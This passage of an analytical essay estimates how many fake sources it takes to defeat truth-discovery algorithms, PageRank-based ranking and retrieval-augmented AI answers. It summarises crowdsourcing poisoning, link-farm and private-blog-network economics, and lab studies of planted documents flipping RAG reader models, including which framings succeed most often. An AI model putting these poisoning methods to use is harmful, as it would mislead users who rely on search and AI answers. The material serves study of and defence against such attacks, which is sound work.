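| 20 | 0.482 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

CATD and ACCU had already fallen to zero at ten fakes, below the predicted range. Maguluri and colleagues describe the observed threshold as 20, but that fits only CRH. CRH could also have failed anywhere from 11 to 20 fakes, since they tested no numbers between 10 and 20.

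A likely reason for the early failure is that honest workers make mistakes too. If 14 of 20 workers label a tweet correctly, the other six have chosen the attacker's answer, because there is only one wrong answer. Ten fakes bring that side to 16 votes. In a plain vote, the attacker would need just nine, one more than the honest margin of eight. In the bookstore data, honest mistakes are spread over many wrong author lists, so few help the attacker. The margin between the true answer and the attacker's answer therefore seems a better guide to k\* than genuine support alone, at least where there are few possible answers.

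Small coalitions sometimes improved the results. ACCU's precision rose from 0.964 with one fake to 1.000 with five, presumably because it had identified the fakes as constant liars and counted their votes in reverse. With ten fakes, it instead classified the fakes as accurate and the honest workers as liars, and got every tweet wrong.

To isolate the effect of estimating reliability, Maguluri and colleagues also replaced each algorithm's weights with a plain majority vote. With one to five fakes, CRH, CATD and ACCU scored 4 to 26 percentage points higher than the vote. TruthFinder was the only one of the four algorithms that amplified small coalitions. With ten fakes, CATD and ACCU scored zero, 29 points below the vote, so the vote must have scored about 0.29. CRH still scored 0.951.

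These tests support the proportional pattern only over a narrow range, with genuine support of roughly 4 to 20 sources. Nobody has shown that it continues to a thousand. The full proof of the theorem is in a companion document, and the tests were used to promote a rival system that ranks sources by records newcomers lack. Still, the rule follows fairly directly from how the algorithms add up weights, and I expect something like it for any method that counts sources and doesn't check for copying.

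### Copy detection

The version of ACCU in those tests leaves out the main idea of Dong and colleagues' paper, which is to detect copying and discount it. A shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one, because independent sources may agree when both are right but rarely make the same mistake.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a probability with Bayes' theorem. In their bookstore experiment they assumed that any pair of sources has a 20% chance of being linked, that a copier copies 80% of its claims, that an independent claim is wrong 20% of the time, and that each question has 100 possible wrong answers. With these settings:

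- Each shared true answer multiplies the odds that the pair is independent by 0.83.
- Each shared false answer divides those odds by about 400.
- Each disagreement multiplies them by 5.

The chance that one of two sites is copying the other starts at 20%. If they share five true answers and disagree on nothing, it rises to 38%. If they instead share four true answers and one false one, it rises to 99.5%. Five disagreements on other questions would bring that down to 6%.

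The algorithm then reduces the votes of likely copiers. Suppose three sites give 1947, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and a linked site has an 80% chance of having copied this claim. The first site counts as one full vote. The second counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, the chance that it did not copy the claim from the first. The third could have copied from either, so it counts as 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. This shortcut gives the three sites a total of 2.14 votes, while an exact calculation over all possible patterns of copying gives 2.08.

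When the algorithm is certain that all the sites are linked, each new one counts for a fifth as much as the one before. The total, 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, never exceeds 1.25 votes. Two independent honest sites of equal accuracy would then outvote any number of detected copies, so k\* would have no finite value.

Copy detection would probably have caught the fakes in the Book-Author test, which gave identical wrong authors for 100 books. Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that it may shift the threshold. It would help less with the tweets. On a yes-or-no question, any two sources that are wrong give the same wrong answer, so a shared error is weak evidence of copying. Even with two possible wrong answers, a shared error divides the odds that the sources are independent by only about 8.

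Detecting copies also seems to matter more than estimating each source's accuracy. Dong and colleagues simulated up to 100 sources, 80% of them copiers. TruthFinder and a version of ACCU without copy detection did worse than plain voting, while the versions with copy detection did best. On their bookstore listings, plain voting got 71% of the books right, ACCU without copy detection 79%, and full ACCU 87%.

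Dong and colleagues also measured how many liars it took to defeat the full algorithm. In a simulated world of 25 other sources, only five of them independent, they added one lying leader and then more and more followers. All the liars gave the same false value on the targeted questions. On the other questions, the followers copied the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise answered at random.

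| Leader's other answers | Share the followers copied | Values to falsify | Liars needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half wrong | 100% | 1 | Failed with 1,000 |
| All true | 100% | 1 | Failed with 1,000 |
| Half wrong | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| Half wrong | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| All true | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| All true | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |
| Half wrong | 50% | 50 | At most 100 |

Every row has the same number of genuine sources, but the number of liars needed to flip the algorithm ranges from 4 to more than 1,000, depending on how independent the liars look.

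When the leader's other answers were all true and the followers copied 80% of them, 4 liars were enough to plant one lie, but planting five took more than 700. The bookstore settings suggest why. If a follower disagrees with its leader on 20 of 100 questions and the 80 answers they share include one lie, the disagreements easily outweigh the lie, and the formula gives about a two-in-a-million chance of copying. With five shared lies, the chance is above 99.99%. An attacker with a single target can therefore stay hidden much more easily than one with several.

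Bara's proof that no method can always identify copies from the reports alone still applies. Dong and colleagues' method looks at many questions at once and assumes that copiers leave a pattern across them, so an attacker who avoids the pattern can defeat it. But each fake source then takes more work to create, because it needs a substantial body of unrelated content.

### Attackers who earn trust first

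The colluders in Maguluri and colleagues' tests lied about every targeted item. A more careful attacker would tell the truth most of the time. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this strategy in *Attack under Disguise*. They looked at crowdsourcing, where a company pays many online workers to label the same items and combines their answers. They attacked the Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 method that estimates how often each worker recognizes a true "yes" and a true "no".

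Their program chose the fake workers' labels to maximize both the number of items whose final label changed and the fake workers' own reliability scores. As a result, the fake workers agreed with honest workers on items they had little chance of changing and lied on items where honest workers already disagreed. In the main experiments, the attacker could see every honest label, an assumption that favors the attacker.

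The results varied greatly between data sets. In one, workers judged whether the smile in a photograph was genuine, with about eight honest labels per picture. When 27% of the workers were fake, which added roughly three fake labels to every eight honest ones, the attack changed nearly half of the answers. Fakes who always contradicted the honest majority had almost no effect, because the model soon rated them as unreliable. But just two disguised fakes, giving 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the answers.

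The disguised attack changed no more than about 2% of the answers on a set of 1,000 tweets, each given 20 labels from a pool of 85 workers. This is apparently the same data that Maguluri and colleagues used. The attack added about seven fake labels per tweet, slightly below the typical honest margin of eight. People also probably agree more readily about a tweet's tone than about whether a smile is sincere. The attack mostly failed because there were many honest workers and they tended to agree. If honest sources are split, a few coordinated liars could flip the answer even to a heavily covered question.

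Numerical answers can be easier to attack, because the algorithm averages them. In CRH, a source's weight can grow without limit as its answers get closer to the current estimate. Fakes that pull the average towards themselves reduce their own error and gain still more weight. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, used this kind of feedback on a set of 700 documents that 38 workers had rated for sentiment from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious (about four), the average error rose to 93.69. One of their defenses splits the workers into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so that a few extreme groups can't move the result very far.

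Later work relaxes the assumption that the attacker knows everything. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* presents a method for attackers to choose which items to label, and what labels to give them, without knowing which algorithm will combine the labels. Tahmasebian et al., in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, compare many such algorithms under attack and treat answering some items honestly as a standard way for attackers to disguise themselves.

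A source can also earn trust on unimportant questions and then use it to lie on an important one. *Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task* (2024), which studies services that report market prices to blockchain programs, warns that a malicious participant may not reveal itself on a task worth $1. A reliability score based on many small tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the participant will do when a lie is worth much more.

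Building a record of accuracy may not cost much on the web, where anyone can copy true facts for almost nothing. Copy detection offers limited protection because it treats shared true answers as only weak evidence of copying. The attacker mainly pays to maintain several sites that look different from one another, and can spread that expense over many lies.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In 2015 Xin Luna Dong, by then at Google, and several colleagues tried to apply these ideas to the whole web. Their method, Knowledge-Based Trust, scored a website by the accuracy of the facts it contained. Software extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages, and a probabilistic model estimated which were true and how trustworthy each of 119 million pages was. The hardest part was distinguishing errors on the pages from errors in extraction. If the software recorded the wrong birthplace for an actor, the page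 might be wrong, or the software might have misread it. The model estimated both kinds of error together by comparing the output of several extraction programs that had read the same pages.

Google presented the method as research rather than as a new way to rank search results. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank, which is based on links. Popular gossip sites, for instance, tended to have a high PageRank but score badly on factual accuracy.

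## What did link farms have to spend to look popular to search engines?

Truth-discovery algorithms compare what sources claim, but a search engine has to select pages before that comparison can start. Google has always done this partly by counting links. Spammers responded with link farms, sets of pages built to link to a target page and raise its ranking. The farm's pages don't need to repeat the target's claim, so in the cost formula they are an expense of raising p, the chance that a planted page reaches the reader model. An attacker who needs three pages to change an answer has to get all three ranked.

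### PageRank as a vote by links

PageRank imagines a reader who wanders the web at random. With probability c, the damping factor, the reader follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise the reader jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there:

**score = c × (sum of votes from linking pages) + (1 − c) / N**

In PageRank, a linking page's vote is its own score divided by the number of links on it. Every page also gets the same baseline score, however worthless it is, and link farms work by collecting that baseline from many pages.

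Suppose a farm has k pages that link only to a target, the target links back to each of them, and nobody else links to any of these pages. Let t be the target's score and b the score of each farm page. Then

**b = ct/k + (1 − c)/N**

**t = ckb + (1 − c)/N**

Substituting the first line into the second gives t = c²t + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N. Because 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to

**t = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N)**

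*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) reaches the same formula and shows that no other arrangement of k pages gives a single target a higher score.

The average page has a score of about 1/N, so at the standard damping factor of 0.85, each farm page adds 0.46 of an average score to the target. Matching a rival with 1,000 times the average score takes 2,176 farm pages, and matching one with 10,000 times the average takes ten times as many. The target's links back to the farm reduce the number needed, because they send part of its score to pages that pass it straight back. Without those links, matching the first rival would take about 7,800 farm pages.

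This cost is proportional to the rival page's standing, not to how much genuine support a claim has. One page on a famous site could be much harder to outrank than a thousand honest pages with few links to them. If a tool passes five documents to its reader model, an attacker's page only has to outrank the fifth. Prominent subjects probably cost more to attack mainly because even their fifth-best page is strong.

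An attacker who wants several pages in the results can use fewer farm pages for each one by linking them together. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's model, the targets of two equal farms score higher if they link to each other instead of back to the farm pages. Each target then scores (1 + ck)/N, where c is the damping factor, k is the number of farm pages per target and N is the number of pages on the web. Reaching 1,000 times the average score therefore takes 1,176 farm pages per target instead of 2,176. A ring of three or more equal farms needs the same number per target as two.

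### Why a few established links change the sum

A farm page has almost nothing to pass on except the small score that every page gets free. An established page passes on score that it has received from the rest of the web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write λ (lambda) for the total vote that reaches the target from outside the farm, and the full formula becomes

**t = (cλ + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N) / (1 − c²)**

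An outside vote of λ therefore raises the target's score as much as λN/(1 − c) additional farm pages would. If a page has 1,000 times the average score and contains 50 links, each link carries a vote of 20 average scores, equivalent to 20/0.15, or about 133 farm pages.

| Rival's score (average = 1) | Farm pages needed | Established links needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 1 |
| 100 | 217 | 2 |
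| 1,000 | 2,176 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 21,764 | 164 |

The last column assumes that the attacker keeps one farm page for the target to exchange links with. These numbers cover only PageRank, which search engines combine with other signals, such as how well a page matches the words of the query.

Spammers could often get links from established sites for free. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards, where spammers could add links themselves. They list the farm's own expenses as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. Those expenses limited a farm's size, but a single domain can hold thousands of pages, so in the early years a farm of 2,176 pages need not have cost much more than a farm of 20.

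### TrustRank and its 178 good sites

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed removing the baseline score that PageRank gives every page. TrustRank uses the PageRank calculation, but the imaginary reader jumps only to a small set of sites that a person has checked. Trust spreads from those sites along links, dividing among the links on each page and shrinking at every step. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

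For a link farm, this removes the k term. The formula becomes t = cλ/(1 − c²), where λ is now only the trust that comes from outside the farm, so a farm with no outside links scores zero even if it has a million pages.

The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find good starting points, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to attract links. The researchers dropped every site that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178. Each was run by a clearly identifiable organization, such as a government body, university or company.

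They then checked a sample of 1,000 other sites drawn evenly from 20 PageRank bands, of which 748 were usable. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest band were spam, although that band held only 665 of the 31 million sites. Half of those in the ninth and tenth bands were spam. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five bands contained virtually no spam. One researcher judged every site, which could have introduced some bias, but the difference is large.

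TrustRank can't distinguish an honest site that nobody links to from an isolated farm, because both receive zero trust. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. This hardly matters for a popular subject, because plenty of linked sites remain, but the only honest page on the Ardmoor library could easily be among the 13 million.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also used the gap between the two scores to find spam. A site probably depends on a farm if its PageRank is high but almost disappears when only known good sites receive the free score. They flagged about 25,000 sites this way, and around 95% of them were the targets of very large farms. They thought spammers would respond by building less regular farms, accepting somewhat lower scores to be harder to detect.

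Link farms still worked for a while. *Purchased Fame* (Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2005 study by Baoning Wu and Brian Davison in which 9% of searches returned at least one spam page in the top ten results.

### A market for links, and Penguin

As search engines learned to discount isolated farms, spammers increasingly paid for links from sites with some standing. Between 2007 and 2011, they hired much of the labor openly on a large outsourcing website. Buyers there typically offered $2 to $4 for a short article. They offered nearly $5 for a link from a page scoring 4 on Google's public 0-to-10 PageRank scale, and one offered more than $25 for a link from a page scoring 8. Basic email accounts cost one or two cents each in bulk, while workers quoted $3 to $6 for a phone-verified account on a classified-ads site. Text and basic accounts were already cheap, and buyers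 paid mostly for reputation or verification.

In April 2012, Google announced a change, which became known as Penguin, that would lower the rankings of sites that broke its quality guidelines (Google, 2012). Search Engine Land's *Google Launches “Penguin Update” Targeting Webspam In Search Results* lists link schemes among Penguin's targets and gives Google's estimate that the change would affect about 3% of searches.

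Link buyers now risked a penalty on top of the money they spent. In 2013, according to Van Goethem and colleagues, Google uncovered a large network of sites that sold links and penalized both the network and its customers. Penalties also made a new kind of attack possible, in which someone buys bad links to a competitor's site to get it penalized.

In *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016), Gary Illyes of Google's ranking team wrote that Penguin would run continuously and would devalue spam instead of lowering the ranking of a whole site. Under this approach, a link that Google recognizes as spam has little or no effect, so the buyer's main loss is the purchase price. If Google ignored nine out of ten bought links, each link that counted would effectively cost ten times its price. Nobody outside Google knows the real proportion.

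### Private blog networks

A private blog network is a link farm made to look like unrelated, ordinary websites. Each site has its own address and regular articles, and the owner sells links from it. The network has to be convincing, rather than large like the early link farms. Van Goethem and colleagues found that the typical network site averaged 833 words per page, compared with 395 for other sites.

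They bought 12 link packages for a total of $427. Eleven sellers reported how many links they had placed:

| Type of package | Number bought | Price | Links placed | Price per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake user profiles on existing sites | 3 | $6 | 26–74 | $0.08–0.23 |
| Private network, cheapest | 1 | $6 | 27 | $0.22 |
| Private network, mid-priced | 4 | $24–30 | 5 | $4.80–6.00 |
| Private network, expensive | 2 | $59–86 | 7–16 | $5.38–8.43 |
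| Mixture of links, including a private network | 1 | $72 | 281 | $0.26 |

Each package promoted a different website. The researchers had revived all 12 sites from expired domains and left them idle for at least four months, so that a change of owner would not distort the results. They then tracked three relevant searches for each site on Google and Bing for three months.

On Google, the expensive packages produced no apparent improvement, and two of the four sites they promoted fell in the rankings. Bing ranked most of the sites much as Google did, but four rose from outside Bing's top 50 to first place. The packages for those four cost $6, $30, $30 and $59, so a higher price didn't reliably buy a better result. The researchers acknowledge that 12 sites are too few to estimate a success rate. All 12 also received links, so there were no untreated sites for comparison. Even so, a jump to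 first place for $6 suggests that the cost of an attack depended at least as much on the search engine's defenses as on the seller's price.

The researchers next trained software to recognize network sites from their content and links. It flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 websites they examined. Some networks had several hundred sites, and the researchers traced many of them through shared servers, registration details or customers. Hiding a network therefore meant paying to make its sites look unrelated. One seller spread about 1,544 domains over several hosting companies at an estimated $20 per domain per month, or roughly $31,000 a month, although shared hosting was available for $5.

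At $20 a month each, a farm of 2,176 apparently separate sites would cost $43,520 a month. But few buyers had to bear such costs alone. Another seller spent an estimated $6,000 a month on 198 domains and 50 servers. The researchers counted 796 new customers in one month, so the network cost the seller less than $8 per new customer. The seller's cheapest package cost $150. Because many customers share a network, each can pay far less to look popular than the infrastructure costs.

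### Buying a reputation that someone else earned

Links to a website usually stay in place after it closes. If its owner lets the domain expire, someone else can register it and benefit from those links. Van Goethem and colleagues found that 78% of the network sites had apparently belonged to someone else before, compared with 48% of the other sites they examined. Both figures are upper limits, because any change in the registration record counted as a change of owner. TrustRank's designers had tried to reduce this problem by choosing starting sites run by stable organizations, but they couldn't ensure that every site those organizations linked to was equally stable.

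Criminals also exploit the reputation of websites that are still active. BuzzFeed News investigated sellers who placed customers' links on hacked sites belonging to journalists, churches, charities, veterans' organizations and others. The links quickly raised the customers' search rankings. Van Goethem and colleagues' count of private networks excludes this trade, so it understates the size of the whole market.

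Recent prices still rise with reputation, though less steeply than PageRank would suggest. BuzzStream's *Link Building Pricing and Costs (Updated for 2026)* (2026) puts the average price of adding a link to an existing article at $179, with a typical range of $20 to $1,500. The average is $461 on sites with a Domain Rating (an industry score for link strength, out of 100) of 80 or more, and $113 on sites rated below 10. Fiedorek's *Costs of link building are way overestimated. A major analysis by Adsy* (2025) describes a survey of 37,542 websites whose prices for guest articles differed by up to 100 times. Both sets of figures come from companies in the link trade and include legitimate marketing, so they are only a rough guide to what a spammer pays.

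At $461 each, the 17 established links in the earlier example would cost $7,837. If the search engine counts the links, that is much cheaper than running 2,176 separate sites for a month. Domain Rating is not PageRank, so the comparison is a better guide to which option is cheaper than to how much it saves. Even a link from a weak site costs $113, because someone has to find a willing owner and agree on terms regardless of the link's value.

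In Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the company introduced rules against three practices that depend on borrowed reputation or cheap volume:

- Expired domain abuse is buying a lapsed address mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's examples include casino material on a former elementary school's site.
- Scaled content abuse is producing many pages of little value to raise rankings, whether with AI or by hand. It includes creating several sites to hide the scale.
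- Site reputation abuse is publishing third-party material on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking.

According to Google's current spam policy, the company generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. A page planted on a respected site therefore starts with an advantage that a new site would need time and links to earn, which helps explain why spammers want established domains.

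Google's rule on site reputation has exceptions that matter for planted claims. It doesn't cover press-release services, syndicated news or sites designed for user-generated content, such as forums, although comments stuffed with promotional links still count as link spam. Google also doesn't apply penalties under this rule to results shown to users in the European Economic Area. For those users, it may instead rank the third-party section separately from the rest of the site, so that the section no longer benefits from the site's reputation.

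### Machine-written sites and AI answers

Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, from March 2026, describes a network of sites that one group built with a language model. Each article page cost less than $2.25 to generate. Researchers at the advertising-security company DoubleVerify found the network after the operators left their instructions to the model visible in the sites' code. Many of the domains had once hosted genuine material, and one had belonged to a financial blogger who had died.

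At $2.25 a page, the text for 2,176 farm pages would cost at most $4,896. The buyers of 2007 to 2011 offered $2 to $4 an article, so the saving per page may be modest, although $2.25 is only an upper limit and each page also included generated pictures. AI seems to have changed speed and labor more than cost. The operators wanted advertising revenue, and many of their articles made little sense. Their network is good evidence that one group can cheaply run 200 sites on lapsed domains, but Axios gives no evidence that the sites changed search rankings or AI answers.

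Google extended the wording of its spam policy to AI answers on May 15, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The old definition covered attempts to manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to Search Engine Land's side-by-side comparison. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land notes that the change introduced no new rules, and Google calls it a clarification of what it was already doing.

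The policy defines spam by the techniques and purpose behind a page, so not every false page is spam. A spam filter may find nothing to flag in a single well-written article with a wrong date. The BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) reports that people were still using the same methods after the change. In February, its reporter had learned that companies were manipulating AI answers on a massive scale, and had needed only 20 minutes to get ChatGPT and Google to repeat the false claim about hot-dog eating. This took no link farm, because no other page covered the subject and there was nothing to outrank.

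## How many planted documents change a retrieval-based answer in laboratory tests?

Researchers build their own RAG systems and add false documents directly to the collection to see how many an attacker needs when honest pages compete with them. They measure the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

A planted document can succeed only if the retriever, the program that selects documents for a question, ranks it high enough to reach the reader model, and the reader model then takes its answer from it instead of from honest documents. In the cost formula, ranking is the last stage of the acceptance probability p, while the reader model's response determines the flip threshold k\*. Some published success rates cover both steps and others only the second, so rates from different papers are hard to compare directly.

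### Five planted texts among millions

Most later experiments build on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets. GPT-4 chose a wrong answer to each question and wrote five texts of about 30 words supporting it. It needed fewer than three attempts per text on average, so the writing cost almost nothing. The researchers added the texts to collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, and the retriever passed the five best matches for each question to the reader model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions. With GPT-4, the rates were similar, at 97%, 93% and 92%.

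The size of the collection mattered little because a planted text has to outrank only the few honest passages that best match the question. The retriever turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Adding a million passages about medieval farming therefore wouldn't change which passages it picks for a question about a company's chief executive. The attacker in this experiment also knew the exact wording of each question and tailored the planted texts to it.

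Planted texts filled an average of 4.8, 5.0 and 4.5 of the five places in the reader model's context for the three collections, respectively, so in most trials the model received little or no honest text. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker who knows the question can fill the context, but weak evidence about how the model answers when it receives both false and true text.

Zou and colleagues also tried simpler attacks, which show that planted texts must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer. Texts that just repeated the question filled all five retrieval places, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 2% to 6% of questions because the texts didn't contain it. Strings of characters optimized to force the answer out of the model were never retrieved, and they succeeded on 1% or 2% of questions.

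False text that was not tailored to the question's wording filled an average of only 1.8 of the five places on the set of web-search questions, yet it succeeded on 57% of the questions. One or two planted texts were probably often enough. If the reader had needed a majority of three, an average of 1.8 could have supplied it for at most 60% of questions, and only if the planted texts had always appeared in groups of exactly three or not at all. However, the honest passages in the other places may not have contained the right answer, so the planted texts may have faced little direct contradiction.

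### Whether planted texts need a majority

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the PoisonedRAG method as effective only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. This would fit a threshold capped by the number of texts retrieved. The paper proposes an attack that uses a single planted text per question, and several later experiments have adopted the same limit.

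The PoisonedRAG method is much less effective with only one planted text, but it still often succeeds. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested it with one text in a collection of 361,000 passages, using the small model Llama 2 7B to generate the answers. The attack succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported.

Some of that difference comes from the scoring. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the output, which could include a reply that mentions the false answer and rejects it. Their manual check gave similar rates, however. In Qian's re-run, the success rate was 64.3% by that measure and 48.2% when GPT-4 judged whether each output endorsed the false answer. Even the lower rate is hard to reconcile with a strict majority rule, under which one planted text should rarely win if two or more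 honest passages contain the right answer.

The content of the planted text seems to matter more than its exact rank. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of writing a single planted document, using four reader models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their own version presents the false answer as a recent change to the accepted one. It succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three question sets, while a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 22% to 46%.

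The web-search questions show most clearly that a planted document can rank highly without changing the answer. The PoisonedRAG method got a planted document into the top five for 88% of questions but changed only 34% to 43% of answers. Lu and colleagues' method got one into the top five for 66% of questions and changed 61% to 63% of answers, so a planted document that reached the top five nearly always changed the answer.

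A likely reason is that an honest page giving the old answer doesn't contradict a planted page that says the answer has changed. The model can treat every honest page as out of date, however many there are. If so, an attacker can use fewer planted pages by explaining why the honest ones differ, at least on questions whose answers could plausibly change.

Lu and colleagues' collections were small, though, which favors the attacker. For one question set, 100 planted documents shared an index with only 115 to 127 honest passages, so planted documents written for other questions took places that honest passages would otherwise have filled. The attack did worst on the largest of the three collections in the main comparison, which had 9,139 honest passages.

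### Adding honest documents

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how genuine documents supporting the correct answer affect an attack that plants one long document. The attacker does not know how users will word their questions, which retriever the system uses or which model reads the results. In the main biomedical test, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in which the retriever passed five documents to GPT-4o mini. The collection initially held one document with the correct answer to each question. The researchers then added up to four more that gave the same answer in different words.

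| Attacker's aim | One correct document | Five correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact | 78.3% | 63.0% |
| Change many facts in a document | 46.8% | 37.6% |

For a single fact, each additional correct document lowered the attacker's success rate by about four percentage points. With five correct documents, the attack still succeeded more than half the time once the planted document had reached the reader.

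These rates apparently cover only the trials in which the planted document reached the top five. With one correct document, this happened in 757 of the 1,000 trials, and the precise published rate, 78.34%, matches 593 successes out of 757. The success rate over all 1,000 trials was therefore 59.3%. With five correct documents, the overall rate must have been below 48%, because the planted document also reached the top five less often.

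A majority rule would predict a much sharper fall. With five places, the reader could receive up to four honest documents alongside the planted one, yet it still gave the false answer in 63% of cases. It probably received fewer than four in some trials, so the planted document was not always outnumbered four to one.

The test includes at most five correct documents. This covers most of the possible numbers of correct documents that a model reading five retrieved documents could see, but it barely tests how documents compete for those five places when a topic is heavily covered.

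The first planted document had most of the effect when the test was reversed, with one correct document kept and the number of planted ones varied. Going from one planted document to five raised the success rate from 78.3% to 90.2% for a single fact and from 46.8% to 53.9% for many facts.

These results suggest that k\* varies from question to question. Ignoring the problem of reaching the top five, k\* in this test was one for roughly 78% of questions, between two and five for 12%, and above five for 10%. An attacker who cares about one question can't know in advance which group it belongs to, but someone who wants to spread many falsehoods can plant one document for each and accept some failures.

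The effect also varied widely by subject. Across all trials, a single planted document changed 95.5% of answers about company financial reports, 74.8% about news events and 59.3% about biomedical research. The model had probably memorized few individual figures from company reports, so it had little information beyond the documents. Ranking also contributed, because the planted document almost always reached the top five for the financial and news questions.

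### Greater retrieval depth and larger collections

If a system passes more documents to its reader model, a planted one should have less influence. Chen, He and colleagues tested this on the biomedical questions by raising the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 20. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Retrieval depth | Planted document reached the reader | Success when it did | Success over all trials |
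|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

Retrieving more documents gave no net protection. It made the planted document more likely to be retrieved but less likely to change the answer once it was, and the two effects cancelled almost exactly. The same happened when the attacker tried to change many facts, with overall success rates of 18.8%, 16.8% and 19.1%.

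Retrieving more documents would probably help more on a well-covered topic than it did in this test. The collection had only one document with the correct answer to each question, so most of the extra documents retrieved couldn't contradict the false one. If twenty honest documents had answered the question, more of the extra documents would have contained the correct answer.

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that only a limited number of fakes are useful. The researchers tried to change which side the system's answer took on opinion questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They altered existing documents that already took the desired side so that the retriever would rank them higher.

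The attack kept improving as the number of altered documents rose from one to ten, but the gains slowed after three. The reader model received three documents, so three altered ones could fill its context in most cases. Additional ones mainly helped when some of the others didn't rank in the top three. The capped threshold predicts this slowdown, although the attack still improved somewhat beyond the cap.

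The attack often worked without filling the context with favorable documents. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama 3 as the reader, it changed the side taken on about half of the topics. On average, it raised the share of favorable documents in the top three by 37 percentage points, or about one more document. Some answers would have changed anyway, since asking the same question twice without an attack changed the side 7% to 10% of the time. The published rates are consistent with a test set of only 30 topics, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

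A better retriever made the attack harder. Against the newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the altered documents rose less than half a place in the ranking on average, and the attack changed the side taken on 30% to 40% of topics. Here the defender reduced p without changing how the reader model weighs documents.

Larger collections reduced success only gradually. Chen, Gong and colleagues found a small decline as their collection grew from 2,000 to 100,000 documents. Qian tested a much wider range, with one planted document per question:

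| Passages in the collection | Planted document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The success rate fell by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. It fell faster than the planted document's chance of reaching the top ten, and Qian suggests that honest passages diluted the document's influence. But the reader in Qian's standard setup received only five passages. Some planted documents may have dropped out of the top five while staying in the top ten, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the reader's behavior.

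A topic becomes more prominent when there are more pages about it, and neither test of collection size measures this. Qian enlarged the collection with passages from across Wikipedia and tried to keep the ratio of relevant passages to questions about the same, which is like moving the Ardmoor library's history into a bigger archive without adding any documents about Ardmoor. Chen, He and colleagues' test with up to five correct documents comes closer to measuring prominence.

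### Do reader models count sources?

The number of planted documents clearly affects the reader model, but people who count sources usually care whether those sources are independent. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested whether the wording of planted passages changes their effect. They removed uncertainty from retrieval by fixing the ten passages that the model received. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer, and two were filler.

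In one version, the six planted passages were nearly identical. In the other, they made the same false claim in different words, as a careful operator of many Sybils would. Lee and Kim call these passages polymorphic. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, answered 500 questions in each version.

| Output | Six near-identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
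| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varying the wording made the attacker's answer almost six times as common. The obvious interpretation is that the model gave repeated text less weight but treated reworded text as independent support. Bara's deduplication software had a similar weakness.

The rate of correct answers doesn't fit this interpretation well. If the model had treated the near-identical passages as a single source, the two correct passages should have won more often against them than against the varied ones, but they won slightly less often. The near-identical copies were effective at preventing the correct answer, though not at producing the attacker's.

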